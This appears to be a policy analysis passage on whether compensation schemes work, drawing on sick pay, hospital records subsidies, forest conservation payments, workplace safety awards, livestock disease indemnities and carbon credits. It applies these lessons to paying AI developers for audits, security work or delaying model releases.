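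*COVID-19 Emergency Sick Leave Has Helped Flatten The Curve* (Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth, 2020) used this variation in a difference-in-differences study, which compares the change in an outcome in places affected by a policy with the change elsewhere. For example, if daily cases rose by 600 in states that gained paid leave and by 1,000 in states that already had it (invented numbers), the estimated effect of the law would be 400 fewer cases a day.

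The real estimate was also around 400 fewer confirmed cases per state per day, or roughly one fewer case a day for every 1,300 workers who gained the right to paid sick leave. The law created this right for workers in 38 states, so the total was about 15,000 fewer cases a day, Ziebarth told Marketplace in *Paid sick leave prevents thousands of COVID cases daily, study says* (2020).

The estimate assumes that cases in the two groups of states would have followed similar paths if Congress had done nothing. Pichler and colleagues adjusted for testing, stay-at-home orders and the general course of the virus, but the comparison was still difficult in spring 2020. Massachusetts and Connecticut, for example, already had sick-leave laws and were in the region that the first wave hit hardest. Case counts also don't show who stayed at home. Parents could use the leave when schools closed, so some of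 the benefit may have come from healthy people having less contact with others.

Two other studies support this result. *Olive Garden’s Expansion Of Paid Sick Leave During COVID-19* compared the restaurant chain's staff with workers at other food service employers, and found that the share of Olive Garden staff who worked while sick fell after the expansion. Before the pandemic reached most of the country, Pichler, Wen and Ziebarth had found that flu rates fell when states required employers to provide sick pay.

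How people got the money may help explain why the American evidence looks stronger. American workers got their leave pay from their employers, while British workers had to apply to a council and wait for a decision. Machin's main recommendation to the inquiry was that employers should pay future isolation support as replacement earnings. Better data may also explain the difference, since no British study had a comparison group as good as the one American state laws provided.

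### Sick people at work and healthy people at home

Paid leave can also keep people at home who would do no harm at work. Pichler and Ziebarth's model of sick pay distinguishes these people from contagious people who go to work. More generous sick pay means fewer contagious people at work and more harmless people at home. Writing for the American Society of Health Economists (ASHEcon, 2020), Ziebarth explained that the model assumes nobody can observe contagiousness, and that employers ignore the harm to others when they provide too little sick pay.

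A simplified example shows when sick pay is worthwhile. Two workers each earn $100 a day and produce work worth $100. One has flu and the other has a sore back, and each would give up $50 to avoid a day of working while unwell. Without sick pay, staying at home would cost each of them $100, so both go to work. If sick pay replaces 80% of their wages, staying at home costs each of them only $20, so both stay there.

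| Effect of staying at home for a day | Worker with flu | Worker with a sore back |
|---|---|---|
| Work lost | −$100 | −$100 |
| Discomfort avoided | +$50 | +$50 |
| Infections avoided | +$300 | none |
| Net benefit to society | +$250 | −$50 |

Sick pay does more good than harm here if more than one in six of the workers it keeps at home is contagious. If a contagious worker would do $1,000 of damage, one in twenty is enough. So a government might reasonably offer much more generous leave in an epidemic than in an ordinary year, even if it expects some abuse.

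The replacement rate also involves a trade-off. At 80%, a healthy worker who doesn't mind the job has no reason to take a day off, because they would lose $20. But an infected worker without symptoms would lose the same amount, and so will also go to work. Raising the rate to 100% removes both workers' reason to go in.

A medical test helps the government pay infectious people without also paying healthy ones. England limited overuse by requiring an instruction to isolate from NHS Test and Trace, and it also applied an income test. Councils rejected two-thirds of applications, so infectious people going unpaid was probably a bigger problem in England than healthy people claiming the money.

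A developer about to release a dangerous AI model is like the contagious worker, and one that collects money for delaying a harmless model is like the worker with the sore back. A government that can't tell the two models apart may still want to pay for delay if the possible harm is large enough. It would waste less money if it paid only after a test had found a danger, but developers often run those tests themselves.

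### From infected workers to AI developers

A worker who loses two weeks' wages may not be able to pay the rent, and isolation payments work partly by relieving that pressure. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue doesn't have that problem, so we can infer almost nothing from the Israeli gaps of 37 and 24 points about how many developers would accept a payment. Compensation does seem to matter to people who aren't poor, since respondents with above-average incomes were over-represented among those who became unsure when Bodas and Peleg removed it. A payment can evidently appeal to people simply because it covers a loss, and it would have to appeal to a rich company for the same reason.

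A developer's loss is much harder to measure than that of a person in isolation. Isolation lasts a week or two, and a payslip shows the lost wages. Even so, Britain chose a flat sum that left many recipients out of pocket. Setting the right payment for a delayed release would be harder, because only the developer can estimate the cost. The costs of audits and security engineering are easier to measure, more like those of quarantine.

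Paying for precautions that developers would have taken anyway is at least as big a risk in AI, as OpenAI's unpaid decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra suggests. The change in Israel between February and March may also carry over. As the danger became more obvious, people needed less persuading, so payment would have increased compliance less. If developers react the same way, a payment would change their behaviour most before a serious accident, when legislators are probably least willing to fund it.

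A government should be wary of paying for a developer's commitments, given the gap in Britain between people's intentions to isolate and their behaviour. Isolation is fairly easy to observe, since neighbours and employers can notice when someone goes out, but few outsiders can tell whether a developer tested a model thoroughly.

The British evidence on testing and reporting seems the most relevant to AI developers, because the behavior it describes depends on private information rather than poverty. An infected person often knows about their symptoms before anyone else does, and a developer is usually the first to learn that its model has a dangerous capability. If a bad test result means an expensive delay, the developer has a reason to test less or keep quiet, much as some British workers avoided reporting positive results. Compensating developers that disclose a problem could weaken that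 motive, just as payments for culled livestock are meant to encourage farmers to report disease.

The American estimate is also an average over millions of people, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. In an epidemic, partial compliance is useful because each additional person who isolates prevents some infections. Persuading four out of five people to isolate would be a great success, but if a payment persuaded four out of five developers, the fifth could still release a dangerous model and might gain customers from the four that waited.

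## Programmes that paid or rewarded compliance

England never found out how many people its isolation payments kept at home, because it had no good comparison group. Programmes for American hospitals and for forest owners in Uganda did have one. The US government also rewards safe workplaces with official recognition. The results look impressive, but nobody has compared these workplaces with similar ones outside the scheme.

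### Electronic records in American hospitals

In 2008 only 9.4% of non-federal hospitals in the United States had electronic health records, according to *Forecasting the Maturation of Electronic Health Record Functions Among US Hospitals*. The following year Congress passed the HITECH Act, which offered money to hospitals and doctors that adopted electronic records. To qualify, a hospital had to install a certified system and make "meaningful use" of it. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes how the standards rose in stages, from recording and reporting clinical information to using it to improve care. From 2015, hospitals and doctors that did not take part received lower payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

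*The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services* puts hospital participation at 98% and total payments to hospitals at $21.8 billion. High participation doesn't prove that the payments led many more hospitals to adopt electronic records, because hospitals that already had them could collect the money too. Adler-Milstein, Furukawa and colleagues (2013) raised this concern in *Early Results From the Hospital Electronic Health Record Incentive Programs*. They pointed out that records systems are worth much more when many hospitals have them and can connect, so a programme that only rewarded existing users would miss most of the benefit.

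HITECH paid acute care hospitals but not others, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha later used this difference to measure additionality. They compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. The adoption rates below come from the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017).

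| Average yearly rise in adoption (percentage points) | Before the payments | After they began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | +11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | +3.2 |

HITECH added 7.8 percentage points a year to the adoption of electronic health records by eligible hospitals, assuming that their adoption would otherwise have sped up only as much as it did at ineligible hospitals. Adler-Milstein and Jha's own estimate was 8 points, according to AJMC's *HITECH Act Resulted in Significant Gains in EHR Adoption in Hospitals*.

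On these numbers, a little over half of the adoption in the payment years was additional. The additional 8 percentage points a year come to about 1,700 hospitals over five years. The government paid acute care hospitals about $21 billion in total, or roughly $5 million per eligible hospital and $12 million per additional hospital with electronic records by 2015. Some of those 1,700 would have adopted electronic records a few years later anyway, so part of the money paid for earlier adoption.

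The comparison is imperfect because psychiatric hospitals are a different kind of business from general ones, and the ineligible hospitals had barely started adopting records systems when the payments began. General hospitals might have sped up more than the ineligible ones even without the money. But HITECH also created a much bigger market for records systems, which may have helped ineligible hospitals adopt them too. If so, the estimate is too low. Eligible hospitals also knew from the start that a penalty was coming, so the 8 points measure the combined effect of the payment and the threat, and we can't tell from the study how well the payment would have worked alone.

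HITECH was less successful at changing what hospitals did with their new systems. Hospitals adopted the functions the programme required sooner than more advanced ones. The programme measured success by processes, such as the number of secure emails a hospital sent, and set no requirements for patients' health, so some critics described it as a "check the box" exercise. It did little to spur the advanced functions that help hospitals exchange records. Adler-Milstein and Jha themselves warned of "real challenges" with data exchange and ease of use, according to Healthcare Dive.

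Inspection was also weak after hospitals had installed the systems, when it mattered most. Approved bodies tested each vendor's product beforehand, but *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* concludes that the programme's later checks "were never effective". *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records* found, with data up to 2023, that small and rural hospitals still lagged behind in advanced use. Asked whether the programme had been good value, Adler-Milstein replied that it might not feel like money well spent yet but would in a decade, as the systems improved (Medical Xpress, 2017). That is a fair defence of paying for infrastructure, but the programme would have disappointed a government that wanted safer care by 2015.

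### Forest owners in Uganda

The Ugandan programme paid people to refrain from doing something profitable, which makes it a closer match for paying a developer to delay a release. From 2011 to 2013 a local conservation charity offered forest owners $28 a year for each hectare they left uncut. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) reports a randomised trial of the programme, in which public lotteries picked 60 of 121 villages to receive the offer. Owners who joined had to enrol all their primary forest. The charity's monitors made spot checks for fresh cutting before it paid owners in cash at the end of each year. An owner who enrolled and then cut trees lost the payment but faced no other penalty.

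The average owner had two hectares and could earn $56 a year, about 5% of average household income. For comparison, a large tree sold for $20 to $40, according to J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services to Enhance Conservation*.

Only 32% of owners in the chosen villages enrolled, but 88% of those complied. Satellite images taken about a year and a half into the programme showed that tree cover had fallen by 4.2% in these villages and by 9.1% in the others. The payments roughly halved the loss, although only about a third of owners enrolled. Those who enrolled may have been likely to cut more than the typical owner without the payments, or their neighbours may have begun to cut less too, but the gap between one half and one third is small enough to be due to chance.

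Jayachandran and colleagues also checked whether the money had gone to people who weren't planning to cut trees. They used the control villages to learn which kinds of owner cut most, then predicted how much each owner in the paid villages would have cut without the programme. Enrolment was almost unrelated to predicted cutting. They also calculated that if the 32% of owners who enrolled had instead been those least likely to cut, the programme would have paid out the same amount and every owner would have complied, but no forest would have been saved.

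The programme seems to have avoided this partly by luck. Most owners who stayed out didn't know about the programme or didn't understand it, and some suspected a plot to take their land. Enrolment therefore depended heavily on who had heard of the offer, and less on how little joining would cost each owner. A better advertised programme might have had lower additionality.

Paid owners could also have protected their enrolled forest and cut trees elsewhere. The satellite comparison allows for much of this, since it covers whole villages, including land outside the contracts and the land of owners who didn't enrol. Jayachandran and colleagues found no sign that owners had moved their cutting to nearby government reserves, or that timber dealers had turned to control villages instead. They couldn't rule out more cutting outside the region. The programme was too small to affect the national timber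 market much, but a larger one might. The programme also had a drawback that tree cover doesn't measure. Owners patrolled their land more and let fewer neighbours gather firewood there, and people without forest tend to be poorer.

A follow-up by the World Bank, *Evaluating the permanence of forest conservation following the end of payments* (2018), examined the same villages in December 2016, after three years without payments.

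| Loss of tree cover | Villages with the offer | Other villages |
|---|---|---|
| Per year, during the programme | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| Per year, afterwards | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| Total, 2011 to 2016 | 37.4% | 46.6% |

After the payments stopped, owners went back to cutting at nearly the normal rate, but they didn't rush to cut the trees they had spared, so the delay in cutting those trees lasted. *Payment for environmental services to reduce deforestation*, a separate study of 268 owners in the same programme, found the same pattern four years after the payments ended.

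The value of that delay depends heavily on what owners do after the payments stop. Jayachandran and colleagues put the cost at $0.46 per tonne of carbon dioxide delayed, more than half of it for administration and monitoring. If owners had immediately cut all the trees they had held off cutting, the benefits would have been only 0.8 times the costs. The ratio would have been 2.4 if they had caught up over four years, and about 15 if they had resumed cutting at the normal rate. The follow-up results are closest to the last case.

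Some economists and psychologists worry that paying people to do something reduces their own willingness to do it, an effect called crowding out. If that had happened in Uganda, owners might have cared less about their forests after the programme than before it. Vorlaufer, Engel and colleagues tested this in *Payments for ecosystem services did not crowd out pro-environmental behavior* (2023). Six years after the last payment, they offered 753 landowners a choice of free eucalyptus and native seedlings. Eucalyptus grows quickly and earns more money in the short term, while native trees are better for soil and groundwater. Owners in villages that had been offered payments chose 61% native seedlings on average, against 58% elsewhere, a difference that was not statistically significant.

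### Flags and awards

Governments can also reward companies with recognition, which costs far less than paying them. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, recommends a presidential medal for AI safety research and a public leaderboard of AI developers, and cites two American precedents.

OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. A workplace that qualifies gets a flag, a listing on OSHA's website and an exemption from routine inspections, although inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. In return, it must maintain a thorough safety system and pass a review every three to five years, according to OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs*.

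Arbel reports that injury rates at these workplaces are about 50% below industry averages. In the latest figures, from OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2024 Injury and Illness Rates*, the rate of recorded injuries and illnesses across 1,006 workplaces outside construction was 53% below average. OSHA concluded that these workplaces had avoided 3,605 injuries and illnesses.

But a workplace can't join unless its injury rate is already below its industry's average. Suppose an industry's factories have injury rates spread evenly from 0 to 8 per 100 workers, with an average of 4. If OSHA admits every factory below 4, the members' average will be 2, or 50% below the industry's, on the day they join, before the programme has prevented any injuries. When OSHA estimates how many injuries the programme has avoided, it attributes the whole gap between the members' average and the industry's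 to the programme.

A fair test would compare participants with similar workplaces that didn't join, or track each workplace's injury rate from before it applied. Congress's audit office found that OSHA had never run such a test (GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs*, 2009). OSHA had commissioned Gallup to survey participants, but only 34% completed the survey and nobody checked their answers. Some workers told the auditors that the programme had fixed hazards they had complained about for years, so it probably prevents some injuries, though the number is unknown.

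The injury rates are also doubtful. Where GAO could compare a workplace's own report with OSHA's on-site review, the two disagreed in 35% of cases. One workplace had reported a rate of zero when the true figure was 1.7. Some employees said managers used the programme's requirements to press them not to report injuries. Four years later, the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General examined 63 on-site reviews in *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) and found that 60% of the rates differed by half or more from those in OSHA's national records.

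OSHA was slow to remove workplaces that no longer deserved to be in the programme. GAO examined 30 participating workplaces where workers had died between 2003 and 2008. OSHA let 17 of them stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one with three separate fatal accidents. The Inspector General found that 13% of participants had above-average injury rates or citations for serious, wilful or repeated violations, and most of them kept their status. A workplace with above-average rates could remain for up to six years. OSHA replied that injury rates are only one of many factors it considers, and that the vast majority of participants have exemplary safety systems.

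OSHA also had a reason to be lenient, because it was trying to expand the programme. Its national office gave each region a target for new members, and the number of participating workplaces, including those in state-run versions, doubled from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. GAO later recorded that OSHA had tightened its monitoring and carried out the auditors' recommendations. But the 2024 evaluation still compares participants with industry averages rather than with similar workplaces outside the programme.

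Arbel's other precedent is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which Congress created in 1987 to encourage better goods and services. It has no cash prize, yet an analysis for the National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated benefits of about 820 times the costs, mostly because firms improved their processes while trying to win. Here too, the firms that apply are probably the ones most interested in improving, and many would have done so without an award. Even if the award caused only 1% of those gains, the benefits would still exceed the costs. But a firm that makes better products keeps much of the benefit, so its net cost c in the compliance condition is already near zero or negative, and a small reward can be enough. Recognition is much less likely to persuade a developer to postpone a valuable release.

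Arbel argues that prestige, unlike a tax credit, is hard to game because a developer can't consistently fake the technical achievement needed to lead a public ranking. That may be true of published research that other scientists can reproduce, but it isn't true of the OSHA flag, which depends partly on numbers that companies report about themselves.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Payment worked best where the government, or the charity acting in its place, could observe what it was paying for. Satellite images show whether a tree is still standing. Officials could check whether a hospital had installed a certified system more easily than whether doctors used it well, and the programme achieved much more installation than good use. Outside audits and published frameworks for AI safety are easy to observe, so paying for them would probably produce more of them, though not necessarily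 good ones. Delay is harder to verify because only the developer knows its original schedule.

The Ugandan payment was also close to the cost of compliance. The average owner had earned $44 from timber in the year before the programme and could now earn $56 by leaving the forest alone. Costs varied widely, though, and 71% of owners had earned nothing from timber that year, so a flat payment could easily have gone mainly to them. Frontier developers have lawyers and lobbyists who will study any offer closely, so the accident that protected additionality in Uganda is unlikely to happen again. Developers that have already adopted a safety measure, or can adopt it most cheaply, will sign up first, much as safe factories apply for OSHA's flag.

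A government could reduce this problem by asking for something no developer does yet, or by paying only for improvement on a past record. It could also copy the rule that owners enrol all their forest. The payment should cover every model above a stated level of capability, because a developer paid to delay one model could otherwise move its staff and chips to another.

How long the effect lasts depends on what the money buys. A hospital that installs electronic records still has them when the payments end, while a forest owner can start cutting the next day. The World Bank's follow-up similarly distinguishes programmes that build an asset, such as newly planted trees, from those that restrict the use of one. In earlier studies of planting programmes in Colombia and Nicaragua, the changes persisted after the payments stopped. Better protection for a model's weights is mostly an asset, so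 a single grant could have a lasting effect, though upkeep would still need funding. Monitoring is more like leaving a forest uncut, because a developer saves money as soon as it stops. A government that pays for monitoring should expect to keep paying or to make it compulsory later.

HITECH included that later penalty. Uganda's results show that payment can work without one, at least for two years, but the threat may explain why nearly every hospital joined. The threat was credible because Congress wrote it into the same law as the payments and because hospitals depend on Medicare for much of their income. The US government has no comparable hold over frontier developers, which sell mainly to businesses and consumers, so it would have to threaten fines or limits on releases. Arbel favours rewards partly because American politicians have little appetite for mandates. If that is right, Congress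 could probably pass payments more easily than penalties, but the hospital study does not estimate what HITECH's payments would have achieved alone.

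## How compensation can reduce care

The hospital and forest programmes wasted some of their money on people who would have complied anyway. Worse, compensation can make the harm it is meant to prevent more likely. A firm that expects someone else to cover its losses may take fewer precautions. A firm that earns money by removing a hazard may create more of it, and people who used to do something out of duty may stop once it has a price. These problems have different causes and remedies, and a given payment to AI developers might cause one of them without the others.

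### Moral hazard

Suppose a firm has a 20% chance of losing 100 in an accident, and precautions costing 5 would cut that chance to 10%. The firm's expected cost depends on who pays for the accident.

| Who pays for the accident | Cost with precautions | Cost without | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm pays for all of it | 15 | 20 | Takes care |
| The government repays 60% | 9 | 8 | Doesn't take care |
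| The government repays 60%, but only if the firm proves it had taken care | 9 | 20 | Takes care |

When the firm bears the whole loss of 100, precautions that cost 5 save it 10 on average. When the government repays 60, an accident costs the firm only 40, so the same precautions save it only 4, less than they cost. In this example, the firm stops taking care once the government repays more than half of the loss.

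If the firm has to prove prior care to be compensated, a firm that skips the precautions also loses the compensation. Taking care then leaves it 11 better off than skipping them, compared with 5 when there is no compensation. Compensation with this condition therefore gives the firm a stronger reason to be careful than no compensation would.

This works only if someone checks whether firms are taking care. If an inspector passes every firm, the expected cost of being careless falls from 20 back to 8, and firms stop taking care. The inspections don't have to be very good, though. In this example, inspectors would need to catch only slightly more than one careless firm in twelve, provided they never failed a careful one.

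Compensation can reduce care when it follows a bad outcome. Liability shields are the most obvious example, but compensation for delay can have the same effect. If the government had repaid OpenAI the revenue it lost by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI would have had less reason to train its next model well, because a developer that trains a model carelessly is more likely to end up with one it can't release. A grant for an audit or a security upgrade doesn't create this problem, because the developer gets the money whether or not anything goes wrong later and still bears its share of the losses from any accident.

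### Repeat infections on poultry farms

Governments have decades of experience with this problem in livestock disease. When a flock in the United States catches highly pathogenic avian influenza, the dangerous form of bird flu, the government has the birds killed and pays the owner their market value. It pays because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and because officials want farmers to report sick birds quickly. *Livestock Disease Indemnity Design When Moral Hazard is Followed by Adverse Selection* (Gramig, Horan and Wolf, 2008) compares these payments, called indemnities, to an insurance policy without premiums. A private insurer would charge a risky farm more, but taxpayers cover every farm free of charge.

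Farms can lower the risk through biosecurity, such as cleaning equipment, limiting visitors and keeping wild birds away from the feed. During the 2014–2015 outbreak, the US Department of Agriculture paid full indemnity whether or not a farm had a biosecurity plan. According to the Federal Register's *Payment of Indemnity and Compensation for Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2024), from 2016 owners of larger farms had to state that they had a plan and were following it to qualify for indemnity, and a 2018 rule added an audit of the plan at least every two years. The auditors looked at paperwork, and no farm failed.

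The next outbreak began in February 2022. By November 2024, the virus had infected 67 commercial farms at least twice, and 19 of them three times or more. The department had paid these 67 farms about $227 million in indemnity, or $3.4 million each on average. That was nearly a fifth of the $1.25 billion it had spent on indemnity and compensation in the outbreak. One producer avoided the required audits, and six of its farms in the same area became infected. Investigators found significant lapses at all six.

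These figures show that the government paid a lot of money to farms without making sure they were careful, but not that the money made farmers careless. Wild birds were the main source of infection in this outbreak, so a turkey farm beside a wetland may catch the virus repeatedly for reasons its owner can't control. The department accepted that even a perfect biosecurity plan can fail. Farmers also bear a good part of the loss. The Congressional Research Service's *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present* (2025) notes that new hens may take up to 20 weeks to start laying, and that egg producers have asked for indemnities that cover more of their losses. A proper test would compare farms with the same exposure to the virus but different levels of compensation.

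The department still thought the risk was serious enough to change the rules. Since 31 December 2024, a farm that has had bird flu can get indemnity for new birds only if it passes an audit, normally in person, before restocking. It must then pass a video audit every six months until its state is free of the disease. Farms in the buffer zone around an infected farm, usually 3 to 10 kilometres away, must also pass an audit before they bring in birds. A farm that brings birds into the infected zone gets no indemnity if they fall ill within 14 days of officials lifting the controls.

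This applies the third row of the table, with an inspection that farms can fail. An auditor who walks around a poultry house may hear air moving through a hole in the wall or find signs of rats, neither of which would appear in a written plan.

The evidence that such audits work is weak. Some farms volunteered for them before the rule. Within 180 days of the audit and restocking, none of the previously infected farms in that group caught the virus again, and only 3% of the farms in buffer zones caught it. But careful farmers are probably more likely to volunteer, much as safe factories are more likely to apply for OSHA's flag. The total number of birds affected by the outbreak has since risen, from about 169 million in April 2025 to 212 million a year later, according to USDA's *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (2026), but we can't learn much about the audits from this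 because the rule mostly doesn't apply to farms that are catching the virus for the first time.

Gillespie (2025) argues in *Are We Subsidizing the Next Pandemic?* that the payments make a human pandemic more likely and that loopholes let many farms take no safety measures. Smaller farms are exempt from both the plans and the audits, but they raise fewer than 3% of American turkeys and 1% of broiler chickens, so the exemption matters less than the number of exempt farms might suggest.

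The government has also begun to pay for precautions directly. The department's animal health agency, APHIS, offers commercial farms free inspections and up to 75% of the cost of fixing the worst problems, with a limit of $25,000 for the largest farms (*Biosecurity Assessments*). In the example above, a 75% subsidy would reduce the firm's cost of precautions from 5 to 1.25. The firm would then take care even with an unconditional promise to repay 60% of its losses, because its expected cost would be 5.25 with precautions and 8 without. The government would spend 9.75 on average instead of 12. Tonsor and Schulz (2018) quote a similar conclusion from the economists Wang and Hennessy, that subsidising prevention is generally better than subsidising the killing of infected herds.

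### Care and honest reporting

Paying farmers less would reduce moral hazard, but it could also discourage them from reporting disease. A farmer usually knows that animals are sick before any official does, and one who expects little compensation may "shoot, shovel and shut up", in the words of slides from Michigan State University. So the payment has to be high enough to encourage reporting and low enough to leave farmers with a reason to take precautions.

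In *Compensation Payments and Animal Disease*, Fraser (2016) works out when a single payment can encourage farmers both to take precautions and to report disease. In the paper's example, a healthy herd is worth 100. If it falls ill, the farmer can report the disease and collect compensation, or sell the animals for 50 without reporting it. A farmer who sells has a 10% chance of getting caught and paying a fine equal to the compensation. Precautions cost 10 and raise the chance of avoiding disease from 55% to 75%.

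Selling the animals is worth 50 minus a tenth of the compensation, so reporting pays better once compensation is above about 45. Precautions make an outbreak 20 percentage points less likely, so they are worth a fifth of the loss that compensation doesn't cover. At a compensation of 50, they are worth the 10 they cost, and above that the farmer stops taking them. The government therefore has to set compensation between about 45 and 50. Fraser's calculation, which allows for farmers who dislike risk, gives a range of 45.2 to 50.5 for the more cautious kind of farmer.

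The range depends heavily on the cost of precautions. If precautions cost 8, the range runs from about 45 to 60. If they cost 12, it disappears, because any payment high enough to encourage reporting is too high to encourage care. Fraser suggests subsidising precautions in places where disease is common. Better detection also helps, because a farmer who is more likely to get caught will report for a smaller payment.

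Gramig and colleagues would use separate policies to encourage reporting and care. In their model, the government fines farmers who conceal an infection, so it can set compensation to encourage care. They point out that full compensation leaves an infected farmer better off than a careful one whose animals stay healthy, because only the careful farmer has paid for precautions. If officials can see a farm's precautions, the best policy is to compensate only farms that meet the required standard. If they can't, they can pay less when a larger share of the herd is infected, since a widespread infection suggests that the farmer did little to prevent it. But diseases like bird flu can spread through careful farms too, so this rule would often penalise farmers for bad luck.

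According to the Michigan State slides, fines are difficult to impose in practice because it is hard to prove who concealed disease. A farmer may only suspect it, and the neighbours' animals may also be sick by the time officials arrive.

An AI developer that finds signs of a dangerous capability in a new model faces a similar choice. Because outsiders may never learn what its tests found, a payment large enough to make disclosure worthwhile would have to cover most of the cost of holding back the model. But a developer compensated that fully would have little financial reason to avoid training a dangerous model. It seems better to penalize developers for concealing test results and, separately, to compensate only those that can show they took the required precautions during training. The penalty would have to be much larger than California's current maximum. Concealment would still be hard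 to prove, because test results are often ambiguous and a developer can say that it saw nothing conclusive.

### Paying firms to stop something they can start

Moral hazard leads a firm to neglect a danger it would rather avoid. A payment can also let the firm profit from the danger. The best-known example comes from climate policy.

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), set up under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gas emissions and sell them to governments and companies in rich countries that had their own targets to meet. *Measuring the Clean Development Mechanism's Performance and Potential* (Wara, 2008) describes it as the first attempt to solve a global environmental problem of this kind through a market. Some of its most profitable projects were at factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. Making it also produces a waste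 gas, HFC-23, which warms the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Burning HFC-23 is cheap, and a factory earned thousands of credits for every tonne it destroyed. According to Stanford FSI's *Reducing Greenhouse Gases*, Wara found that the credits were worth more than four times what the reductions cost.

With a margin like that, a factory could make money by producing more waste gas and then destroying it. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, looked for this in data from the projects. Factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it than when they could. A factory can change how much of the gas it makes by adjusting the process, so it could easily have responded to the price of credits.

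A clearer case came from Russia, under a related scheme called Joint Implementation. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss studied three projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, another powerful greenhouse gas. In 2011 the operators dropped the safeguards that had limited their credits and raised production of the gases to unprecedented levels, according to SEI's *Joint Implementation undermined global climate ambition, study finds*. In Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, Schneider said such projects were particularly vulnerable because each tonne earned so many credits.

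The timing is strong evidence, since all three projects increased production at once. But according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*, Kollmuss said the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the researchers' claims.

Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, dispute how much damage these incentives did in the CDM. Some factories also destroyed gas for which they received no credits. Suppose one factory would normally release 100 tonnes but makes and destroys 120 to earn more credits, while a second destroys its usual 100 tonnes and gets credit for only 80. Together they have prevented 200 tonnes of emissions and sold credits for 200 tonnes, so the total is right even though the first factory cheated. Munnings and colleagues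 think over-crediting and under-crediting probably came close to cancelling out across the CDM. If so, the credits roughly matched the emissions prevented, but factories still responded to the incentive, and the balance depended on rules that gave some of them too little credit.

In 2011 the CDM's board lowered the amount of waste gas per tonne of refrigerant for which a factory could claim credits. The European Union stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market from 2013. Nearly two-thirds of all Joint Implementation credits had gone to that market, according to SEI, so the ban removed the main market for HFC-23 credits.

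A regulator could also have reimbursed part of what the factories spent on destroying the gas. If destroying a tonne costs $1 and earns $4 in credits, a factory gains $3 on every extra tonne, less the cost of making the gas. If the government instead repays 75% of the cost of destruction, as it does for American poultry farms, the factory loses 25 cents on every extra tonne. A payment that covers only part of the cost of removing a hazard can't make it profitable to create more of it.

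### What a developer could do

The same rule protects most payments for AI safety. A developer that gets back three-quarters of the price of an audit won't build riskier models just to need more audits. The danger is greater when a government pays for delay, because there is no bill to reimburse. Suppose it pays $10 million for each week that a developer postpones a release. A developer could announce a date eight weeks earlier than it had intended, postpone the release to the original date and collect $80 million without changing its plans. It could also start work on a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous, because the government might pay it to stop. Paying for each dangerous capability found and removed would be worse still, because it would be the closest to paying for waste gas by the tonne.

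A developer could also hold back ordinary safety work until someone pays for it. If Congress were debating a grant for security upgrades, a company that had planned to spend $40 million of its own money on them this year might wait to see whether the bill passed. The public would then bear a higher risk for a year or more, and later pay for work it would have got for free. Developers haven't yet had such a grant to wait for, so there is no record of how they would behave. A company that suddenly deleted a routine test from its published safety framework would attract attention, but it could more easily postpone work that the framework never mentioned.

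The government can remove the motive to wait by also paying developers that have already done the work, as HITECH did with hospitals, but more of the money then goes to work they would have done anyway. Paying only for improvement costs less, but it rewards companies with a poor record and gives the others a reason to let theirs get worse. The best compromise is probably to measure improvement from a date before anyone proposed the scheme, when developers had no reason to adjust their behaviour. But AI changes so fast that this baseline would be out of date within a year or two, and developers would know that a new one was coming.

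Refusing to pay is the most reliable defence against a company that creates a danger on purpose. If a developer knows that the government will order it to stop a reckless project, it gains nothing by starting one. But the refusal has to be believable. A government without the legal power to stop a release might have to pay to prevent a disaster, and a developer that understood this would be in a strong bargaining position. So payments for delay are safest in a country that could also order the delay.

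### When money replaces a sense of duty

Crowding out works through people's motives, so it can occur even when nobody is trying to exploit a scheme. The standard example is *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents arrived late to collect their children, a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels for parents who were more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals at those centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks, with no such change at the four centres without a fine. They stayed at the higher level after the six centres dropped the fine.

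Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on a teacher, and stopped feeling guilty when they could pay for the extra time. Or they may not have known what would happen to a parent who was often late until they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge.

The study concerned a penalty, so it is at least as much a warning about weak mandates as about payments. A frontier developer might conclude from a maximum fine of $1 million that breaking a safety rule is a minor expense, when it had feared something much worse. This effect wouldn't depend on anyone at the company feeling guilty.

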